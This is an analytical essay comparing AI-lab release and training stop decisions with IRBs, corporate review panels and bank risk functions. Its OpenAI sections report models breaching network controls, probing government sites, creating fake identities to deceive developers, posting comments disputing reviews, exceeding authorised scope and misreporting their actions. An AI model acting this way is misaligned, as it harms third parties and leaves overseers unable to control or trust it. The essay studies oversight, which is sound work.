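The evidence was substantial. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra would still need other safeguards to catch about one request in twelve. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The model worked on a very hard task, but it could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

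On 28 September, however, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the released version, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes attacks in which the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The Institute's tests measured different things from the tests on which OpenAI based the release, so both results can be correct. But OpenAI had chosen the tests it relied on, and they did not reveal this behaviour.

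Part of the burden of the restrictions fell on users. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. OpenAI did not estimate the lost revenue.

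The SAG's instructions favour this kind of targeted outcome, but it is unclear how much the group influenced it. In its post, OpenAI uses the framework's standard, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but does not say who applied it or whether anyone disagreed.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's first pause began soon after the Hugging Face incident. The company stopped its frontier models from running code and using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the halt to July, so the post of 18 August described a decision made some weeks earlier.

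OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, but estimates that monitoring a model as it runs takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

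The same post contains an unusually specific rule for stopping work. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, and the teams don't have to persuade the chief executive before pausing.

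On 20 September, an agent in a training task was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied, the teams missed it by a wide margin. They may have had a reason, such as the software not classing the alarm as a critical breach, but the published timeline does not include one.

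OpenAI has since built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If people spent most of those two and a half hours on 20 September deciding what to do, the system would have saved little time. The system now also stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, which is more relevant to the problem of slow decisions.

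The wider pause was a separate decision. 日本時事新聞 dates it from 20 September to 1 October, but OpenAI's report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), says the company stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon reports that this second decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Other training may therefore have continued for up to five days on infrastructure with a known gap.

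OpenAI attributed the wider pause to a false assumption in its safety case, its written argument that the training was safe. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false. Writing down assumptions is useful here because people who disagree about the overall danger can still agree that an assumption has failed. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, and it then trained its frontier models with no internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports.

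The second pause also shows the limits of the first. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI has not said who judged in August that the large run could safely restart.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave as reasons the model's worse results than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet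 the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

These failings matter under the Preparedness Framework for a model as capable as Astra, although they are not among the three capabilities the framework tracks. OpenAI had said on 1 September that safeguards for such a model must protect against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. A model that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did weakens that protection and makes its unauthorised actions harder for the user to notice.

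The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update, when it listed deception and reliability among the reasons that could block a launch. However, the safety staff in 2026 had evaluations on which the new model scored worse than the old one, while the testers in 2025 had an impression. The cancellation therefore suggests that OpenAI will act on a measured decline in behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether testers could now stop a launch without such measurements.

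AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI lost some of its work on the model but kept the base model for later versions. It has not published the scores or the level a model must reach, or said whether employees could keep using GPT-6.1.

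### Who made these decisions?

No available source says whether the SAG, the leadership or the SSC decided on any of these stops. OpenAI's three posts of August and early September mention none of them. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1, but could have made that decision, recommended it or only announced it. 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's November document describes the general roles of the SAG and the SSC but doesn't attribute the September pause to either.

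The leadership most likely stopped the release of GPT-6.1, since it has the final say on releases. It is less clear who stopped the training runs, because the teams who receive an alarm can stop a single job themselves. The SSC may have intervened in either case, but none of the accounts of these stops connects them with the times Kolter says the SSC used its authority.

What the cancellation means depends on who made the decision and whether anyone objected. If the SSC halted GPT-6.1 over the chief executive's objection, the veto has binding force. If the SAG recommended cancellation and the chief executive agreed, its advice was persuasive in this case. If the chief executive had already lost interest in the model, the reviewers didn't need to restrain anyone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed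 the cancellation but said outsiders need a way to determine how such decisions are made. OpenAI could help by naming the body that decided and saying whether anyone objected, neither of which would help an attacker.

### Did the process work?

The simplest explanation is that the safety process worked as designed. Staff tested GPT-6.1 and found that it was worse than its predecessor in two important respects, and the company did not release it. OpenAI had also delayed a model before the summer's incidents, when no scandal had forced it to. In July 2025, Altman postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests, and OpenAI released it about four weeks later. Waiting was sensible because OpenAI could not have taken the weights back after releasing them.

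Outside pressure is a strong alternative explanation for the stops of 2026. They all followed the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI cites as a reason for slowing down. According to Condon, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow development, and the wider September pause came within hours of another embarrassing disclosure. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to expect an immediate order from Washington.

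Pressure also doesn't explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but cancelled GPT-6.1 the same month. Both decisions came after the Hugging Face incident, and both models carried the same brand. The known difference is that GPT-6.1 did worse on the two evaluations. The incidents probably made OpenAI stricter about what it would accept, and the evaluations then determined which model failed.

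Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Jackson is unconvinced, because many people at AI companies sincerely believe in the danger and investors had been reacting badly to safety news. The day before the company's own conference was also a poor time to make the announcement if it wanted only attention.

OpenAI may simply have lost little by cancelling GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI intended to build later versions on the same base model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Since GPT-6.1 was due in October, customers waited about two to six weeks longer for an improved model. OpenAI could not have known exactly how long the repair would take, but it knew it was giving up only one version.

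The training pauses probably set OpenAI back more, because they delayed every model that depended on the work. OpenAI later said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The pauses are therefore better evidence that OpenAI will accept a loss for safety, but weaker evidence about its review bodies, because the models had just escaped their restrictions and almost any manager would have seen a reason to stop.

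The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence best supports a combination. OpenAI's tests found a real problem, the summer's incidents made managers less willing to overlook it, and they had less to lose by acting on it because a successor was expected. But nobody has shown that OpenAI's leadership wanted to release GPT-6.1 and lost the argument, so the case is weak evidence that a review body could bind the company.

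### Refusals at Google and Anthropic

Google's best-known refusal to launch a product turned out to be costly. In 2020, its researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer wanted to let outsiders use a capable chatbot called Meena. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives refused more than once, saying the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google hurried out a competitor. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back.

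That sum also bought technology and people that Google might have wanted anyway, so it can't all be attributed to caution. Google may also have had commercial reasons to refuse, since a chatbot could threaten its search business. But it kept refusing for years despite objections from the people who had built the product. None of the OpenAI cases offers comparable evidence of resistance from the builders.

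Anthropic says in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The delay let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT, although nobody can know how Claude would have fared in 2022. Anthropic published its first safety framework only in September 2023, so the decision to wait did not come from a formal threshold.

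In April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model from general release. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had a framework by then, but according to the model's system card, the document that reports its tests, the decision did not stem from that framework's requirements. Management was therefore more cautious than the written rules required, and less cautious managers could have released the model under the same rules.

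## How much do institutional review boards constrain research?

US law gives managers of medical research less freedom than Anthropic's managers had when they were free to decide whether to release Mythos Preview. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people, must approve a drug trial before researchers enrol anyone, and nobody else in the institution can approve it instead.

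Congress required institutional review boards in 1974, two years after the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis in a study at Tuskegee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 2,300 boards in its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

### What the law lets a board do

The boards' powers come from *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports, and 19 other federal departments and agencies follow a version of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds the trials.

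Under the most important rule, section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations, officials such as deans may reject research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group in either direction. The federal rule also causes delay, because a study has to wait for the board to meet even if no member objects to it.

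Both this section and the FDA's matching rule, *Review by institution*, require officials to have the approval of "an IRB", which can be any board. Neither rule by itself stops an applicant who dislikes one board's answer from trying another. Institutions with HHS funding have less choice because they must name the boards they use in advance. A company testing a device with its own money can choose among independent boards, which belong to no research institution and charge for their reviews.

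Section 46.113 lets a board suspend or end its approval of an ongoing study if the researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. This makes it safer to approve a study before everything about it is known, because the board can correct a mistake. But the board must learn of a problem before it can act. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and some boards also visit research sites. Of the 11 boards that GAO interviewed, four of the five attached to institutions and two of the six independent ones routinely visited sites.

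*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), a GAO investigator's testimony to Congress, reports that a man in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug died in 2002 after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure. The review board could have stopped the trial at any point in those 22 days, but the FDA found that the board had not adequately supervised it.

Section 46.110 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows expedited review for minor changes to approved studies and for listed types of research that pose minimal risk. One experienced member can decide alone, with all the board's powers except the power to disapprove the research. Only the full board can disapprove research, at a meeting with a majority of members present, including at least one who is not a scientist.

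This rule saves time on harmless studies and protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer. It also leaves most mistaken approvals without the second review that every refusal gets. The main safeguard against careless approval is the limit on which studies qualify for the fast route. An AI company that copied the arrangement for small updates would need a similar limit.

A refusal also takes more work than an approval. Under section 46.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The rule is fair, but it gives a board with doubts about a study some reason to ask for changes instead of refusing.

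### Rejections, changes and delays

The federal government does not collect rejection rates. It asks each registered board how many protocols (detailed study plans) it reviews, but these figures are unreliable. GAO found that one organisation with eight boards had reported their combined total for each board. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review, concluded that there was no national mechanism for systematically gathering evidence on how boards affect research.

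Researchers have mostly studied the aspects of review boards that are easy to observe. In 2011, Abbott and Grady systematically reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. They found that boards differed in how they applied the regulations, how long they took and what they decided, but no study had measured whether review protected anyone. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) covered 198 papers. About three quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

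A 2006 paper by Green, Lowery and colleagues gives a rare direct comparison of review boards, because they sought approval for the same observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it an expedited review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286.

Local conditions may explain some of this variation, but they can hardly explain a range from "no review needed" to "too dangerous to allow". The one rejection is also poor evidence of good judgement, since 42 other sites let the study go ahead. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* likewise found that boards sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions to identical protocols. It concluded that there was too little evidence to estimate the total burden.

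Since 2020, HHS has required most multi-site research that it supports to use a single board, to avoid duplicate reviews. This removes conflicting demands from different boards, but also the chance that a second board will notice what the first one missed. A single mistaken approval now applies at every site.

Boards ask for changes far more often than they refuse. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews, the panel did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, although the regulations require a board to find the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits. In 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, the panel did not address ways to reduce the risk.

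Counting required changes would therefore make these panels look stricter than they were. A board can easily correct a consent form in a meeting, and a researcher loses little by rewording it. Redesigning a trial to make it safer requires more expertise from the board and is a greater burden on the researcher.

A board that focuses on the consent form can still get it wrong. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites took part in a trial that gave premature babies oxygen at the higher or lower end of the accepted range. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees boards, later found that consent documents approved at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable"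 should mean. It was still finishing that guidance in January 2023.

### The device that did not exist

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested the review system with an invented medical device, company and doctor. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they called the device Adhesiabloc and modelled it on a product the FDA had withdrawn from the market. It was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent a deliberately vague protocol to three independent boards, which they had picked for requiring little initial paperwork.

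The first, Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for minor edits, such as a consent form that a fifth-grader could understand, and then approved the study unanimously. According to Kutz, its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Coast did not check the FDA's public database, where a quick search would have turned up no such clearance. It also never asked to see the animal tests that the protocol mentioned.

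The second board did ask for those tests. The third wanted a diagram of the incisions and unanimously rejected the protocol, which one member called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators lacked the expertise to answer either board's questions and withdrew.

All three boards had the same legal veto. The two careful boards used it to demand evidence that the investigators could not supply. Coast instead accepted, without checking, a claim it could have verified in minutes. None of the three questioned the doctor's forged medical licence.

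Three boards chosen for light paperwork are not enough to estimate how many boards are careless, but they show that an applicant could find one. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and a few weeks after the hearing Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* that it was shutting down.

The investigators also set up a fake review board with a website, a mailbox for an address and the slogan "Fast Approval!" One company asked it to approve adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The fake board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product.

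### Boards that live on fees

Independent boards have since taken over much of the work. Their share of reviews of research on investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, though GAO reports that pandemic restrictions on universities and hospitals may have affected the figures for 2020 and 2021. Two companies with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of these reviews by independent boards in 2021.

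Applicants like independent boards partly because they are fast. In a 2019 RAND study of 263 government, hospital and university boards, a full review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university ones. GAO's own sample was much smaller but included independent boards. Two of them said they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks.

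Independent review boards can be faster than university boards without being less careful. They often meet at least once a week, pay their members and employ more staff, while university boards rely on unpaid professors who have other work. Some university boards also spend time improving a study's design, which may help the science without making anyone safer.

The more serious concern is who pays for the review. Rosenfeld, a former chief executive of Western IRB, told Coons that when the industry began, people doubted whether ethical review could be done for profit, since sponsors and scientists, not participants, paid for it. Three of the experts GAO interviewed thought a for-profit board might be more inclined to approve a protocol quickly to satisfy a client.

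Federal rules bar board members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but do not require a board to manage the conflicts of the organisation that runs it. Some independent boards do so voluntarily by forbidding members to hold shares in the company that runs the board, keeping its sales staff out of board meetings and restricting what members can learn about its finances. These precautions are sensible, but some of GAO's experts pointed out that nobody has shown they lead to more ethical decisions.

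Even the rule on members' conflicts of interest depends on people obeying it. In a 2015 survey of academic boards, cited by GAO, 25% of members who reported a conflict had voted on a protocol it affected.

Regulators rarely inspect review boards. The FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year from 2010 to 2021, and OHRP inspected about seven, less than 1% of those it oversees. The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections overall and in 7% of those at independent boards. Its formal letters to offenders most often concerned missing minutes and written procedures, but a board could keep both in order and still make bad decisions.

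According to updates on the GAO website, the FDA found in 2024 that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

### What forty approvals in a row prove

Suppose an outsider knows only that a board has approved its last forty submissions. A rubber stamp, which approves everything, would certainly produce this run. A board that rejects 5% of submissions would produce it about 13% of the time (0.95^40). A rubber stamp is therefore about eight times as likely to produce the run. If the outsider had thought the two kinds of board equally likely, the chance that this one is a rubber stamp is now 89%.

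But researchers learn what a board dislikes. If they fix or withdraw weak proposals before submitting them, so the same board would reject only 1% of those it reviews, it has a 67% chance of approving forty in a row. The ratio then falls to about 1.5 to 1, and the outsider's estimate rises only from 50% to 60%.

| Share of submissions the board would reject | Chance of forty approvals in a row | Ratio in favour of a rubber stamp | Chance of a rubber stamp, starting from even odds |
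|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 68 to 1 | 99% |
| 5% | 13% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

If a board rejects 1% of proposals, a run of about 200 approvals provides as much evidence as a run of 40 would at a 5% rejection rate. A low rejection rate is therefore least informative about the boards that applicants fear most. Those boards may constrain research most, because they constrain it before researchers submit anything.

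The calculation assumes that each decision is independent of the others and that the outsider knows what a careful board would reject. It also applies only to full reviews. On the expedited track, forty approvals in a row are no evidence, because the reviewer cannot disapprove a study. The useful figure there is how often reviewers send a study to the full board.

### Measuring constraint more directly

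The changes a review board requires are a better measure of how much it constrains research when they are sorted by what they affect. A board that lowers a dose, adds a rule for stopping a trial early or excludes patients at special risk has changed what happens to participants, but one that only edits consent forms may have changed little. Comparing the researcher's first submission with the version that went ahead would be enough to show which kinds of changes were made.

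Withdrawals can reveal constraint that rejection rates miss. For example, the GAO's investigators withdrew their fake study from both of the boards that had seen through it, so a tally of final decisions at the second board might show no rejection. But researchers also withdraw proposals because they lose funding or change jobs, so a board would have to ask them why they withdrew. Proposals that researchers never submit can be discovered only through interviews, if at all.

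Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful board catches four in five planted flaws and a rubber-stamp board catches none. The rubber-stamp board is then five times as likely as the careful one to miss a single flaw and 25 times as likely to miss two out of two, so two tests would be more informative than forty ordinary approvals.

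Submitting a fake proposal is a better test of whether reviewers spot problems than of whether they will refuse someone they depend on. They may readily reject a bad proposal from an unfamiliar company and still approve a doubtful one from their largest client. Inside a company, it would also be hard to invent a flagship product without the committee noticing. A tester could instead plant an error, such as a missing test result, in the evidence for a real product and correct it before anyone relied on it.

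In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS convene experts to examine ways of measuring how well boards protect people, and it listed mock protocols among the options. HHS held several meetings. The agenda it published for one of them covers monitoring after approval, accreditation, peer review and participants' experience, but not mock protocols. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS adopted no new measure.

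### Facebook's experiment on moods

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether seeing fewer positive or fewer negative posts would change what they wrote. The effect was tiny. When the study appeared in 2014, with co-authors from Cornell University, many readers were angry that the subjects had not knowingly agreed to take part.

No IRB had reviewed the experiment in advance, for two reasons that were each defensible. The federal rules did not cover Facebook, a private company spending its own money. Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and the Cornell professor had seen only the results. *IRB Collaborations With Tech Companies Could Mean What to the IRB?* (2017) reports that such partnerships between companies and universities have become more common.

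In October 2014, Facebook announced an internal review process for research. Collaborations with academics and studies of particular groups or deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would need an enhanced review before they began. The review panel consisted of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, later described the process in an article, arguing that existing ethical guidelines do not always fit industry research and that companies should develop their own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* presents their article as the first account of the process.

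The new process would have covered the 2012 experiment, because it concerned emotions and involved academics. But Facebook's announcement did not mention any power for the panel to stop a study that a senior executive wanted. The process also applied only if someone recognised a project as research. A product team could make a similar change to the news feed to increase the time people spend on the site, and call it an ordinary product test.

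### Stanford's condition on funding

An ordinary IRB would have been the wrong body to address some of the larger questions about Facebook's experiment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, when they assess a study's risks. For example, a study of a persuasive chatbot could treat its forty volunteers well and still produce a tool for manipulating millions of people.

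Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to examine risks that IRBs leave out. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found it, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the idea came from a colleague's email about a rejected grant. The colleague, the philosopher Debra Satz, had remarked that IRBs looked at risks to human subjects but not to society.

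*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a review process used by a Stanford AI funding programme. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, setting out the risks to society and what they will do about them. The programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund on merit. A panel of scholars from several fields then examines the statements and may ask for changes or further discussion. Researchers do not get the money until they have completed the process.

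In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups, misuse of the results, and data that represented some people poorly. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

This is better evidence of constraint than a rejection rate because it concerns changes to the work, but it is still weak. Researchers reported on themselves to the people who ran the review, and there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects. All of the researchers were willing to return, which could mean that they found the review useful or that it required little of them.

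The timing is probably as important as the condition. Applicants write their statements before they have hired staff or collected data, when plans are still easy to change. They also have a strong reason to answer the panel's questions. The panel needed only a funder that agreed to wait, not a law. But a researcher with money from elsewhere can avoid the review, and its influence is likely to fall once the grant has been paid out. Still, the arrangement has lasted. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on five years of running it when they urged the National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grants.

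### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

Institutional review boards have legal force that an AI company's internal committee may lack. A university president who starts a trial without the board's approval breaks federal rules and may lose the university's research funding. If an AI company's chief executive ignores an internal committee, the company may only have broken its own policy, which it can rewrite.

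An IRB also reviews something better defined than an AI risk committee does. A study protocol states how many people will take part, what the researchers will do to them and when the study will end, and researchers must report changes to the board before making them. An AI company can't list everything that millions of customers will do with a model, and it may update the model many times after release, so approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. Research subjects can also normally read a consent form and decline, whereas the victim of a cyberattack never agreed to the release of the model used in it.

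Financial interests do not clearly separate institutional review boards from internal AI committees. Universities earn grants from the studies their boards approve, and independent boards compete for business from the companies whose studies they review. To limit these conflicts, some universities bar the official who raises research funding from sitting on the board, and some independent boards forbid their members to own shares in the company. Under similar rules at an AI company, the head of product could not vote on a launch, nor could anyone whose shares would rise in value if it succeeded, which would leave few senior employees to serve on the committee.

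A company could immediately adopt the one-way rule of section 46.112 by letting its chief executive cancel a release that the committee has approved but not launch one that it has refused. Stanford's method would be easier to enforce from day to day. If a training run could not get computing power until the reviewers had finished, the project team would have to go to them early enough for their questions to make a difference. The weak point would be whoever allocates the computing power, because that person would have to refuse a colleague with an urgent project and perhaps the chief executive's support.

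## What keeps managers from overriding a risk function?

An employee who withholds computing power from an unreviewed project needs some assurance that the chief executive will not reverse the refusal. US law gives institutional review boards that assurance, but most risk functions lack it. A bank's executives can raise a trading limit, and a NASA manager could waive a rule that grounded the space shuttle. Executives and managers might still hold back if the reviewers are independent enough to resist, or if an override requires written reasons.

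### Powerful risk officers and safer banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether American banks with powerful risk managers came through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 better than others. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 to build a yearly index of how strong and independent each risk function was.

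Four of the index's six ingredients concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay (excluding shares and options) compares with the chief executive's total pay. The other two are whether the board committee that oversees risk had at least one independent member who had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee that year. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the variation in the ingredients as possible, so the weights come from the data rather than the researchers' opinions.

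A risk officer's pay is a reasonable but indirect sign of power. None of the six ingredients measures whether the officer could stop a trade or how often the chief executive overruled the officer. By 2008 the title alone no longer distinguished one bank from another, because all of the banks had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994.

The main measure of danger in the study is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index had been one standard deviation higher the year before, its tail risk was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. This is a modest difference, equivalent to an average fall on those days of 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%.

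During the crisis, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand had 10.6% less tail risk and fewer bad loans, and their return on assets was higher by 89% of the average for those two years. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these effects because they come from comparing different banks in an unusual period. As expected, banks with higher scores also seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this link lost statistical significance once the calculation allowed for the disproportionate holdings of the largest banks.

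Banks with strong risk functions had higher share returns during the crisis, but in other years the strength of the risk function had no link to returns. An executive who wanted to weaken the risk function could therefore point to a long period in which it seemed to have earned investors nothing extra.

### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well. The officer's standing would then reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, so their attitude to risk apparently persisted despite those losses.

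The researchers first compared each bank with itself over time to remove the influence of any constant attitude to risk. The link between the index and tail risk remained. But attitudes can change, for example if a new chief executive decides to cut risk and promotes the risk officer in the same month. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They argue that these reforms could affect a bank's later risk only by encouraging it to reform its own risk function. A higher predicted index was still linked to lower tail risk.

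The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because banks of similar size face similar regulation and enter similar markets, either of which could have changed their risks directly. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole link.

Their results also don't show which feature a company should copy. They replaced the index with two separate measures, the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a statistically significant link to tail risk.

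### Reporting to the board

The index does not cover whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined this for 85 large US banks. Over the 18 months from July 2007, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than banks whose officer reported to neither the board nor the chief executive, after adjusting for other differences. If the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower. Both differences are about as large as the average loss across the 85 banks, which was 26%.

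The estimates are probably too large to believe. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The calculation also adjusts for 14 other characteristics, so two or three unusual banks could produce such a result. The researchers also could not rule out that better-run banks had chosen the direct line to the board. Kirschenmann (2011) asked in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, a set of comments on an earlier draft, whether banks that took more risk were more or less likely to have good risk governance in the first place.

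Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to share returns. Aebi and colleagues estimate that banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met more than about six times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some calculations did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time. Reporting directly to the board therefore protects a risk officer only if the directors want less risk than the chief executive does.

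Other studies have mixed findings. Keys and colleagues (2009), whose work Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders that gave their risk manager a larger share of top executives' pay. But Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large US banks increased their holdings of new and complex derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that the appointment made other managers feel freer to take risks, because somebody else was responsible for watching them. Both findings could hold if a risk officer's power matters more than the title, in which case having a risk officer with little power could be worse than having none.

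An AI company could easily copy a bank risk officer's pay and reporting line, but it might get less from them than a bank does. Share prices and loan defaults show within a few years whether a bank has taken too much risk, and its shareholders bear much of the loss. An AI developer may never learn how close a model came to causing a disaster, and most of the victims would be outsiders. Its directors therefore have less financial reason to support a risk officer than bank directors had, and even bank directors often wanted more risk.

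### How Lehman Brothers got around its limits

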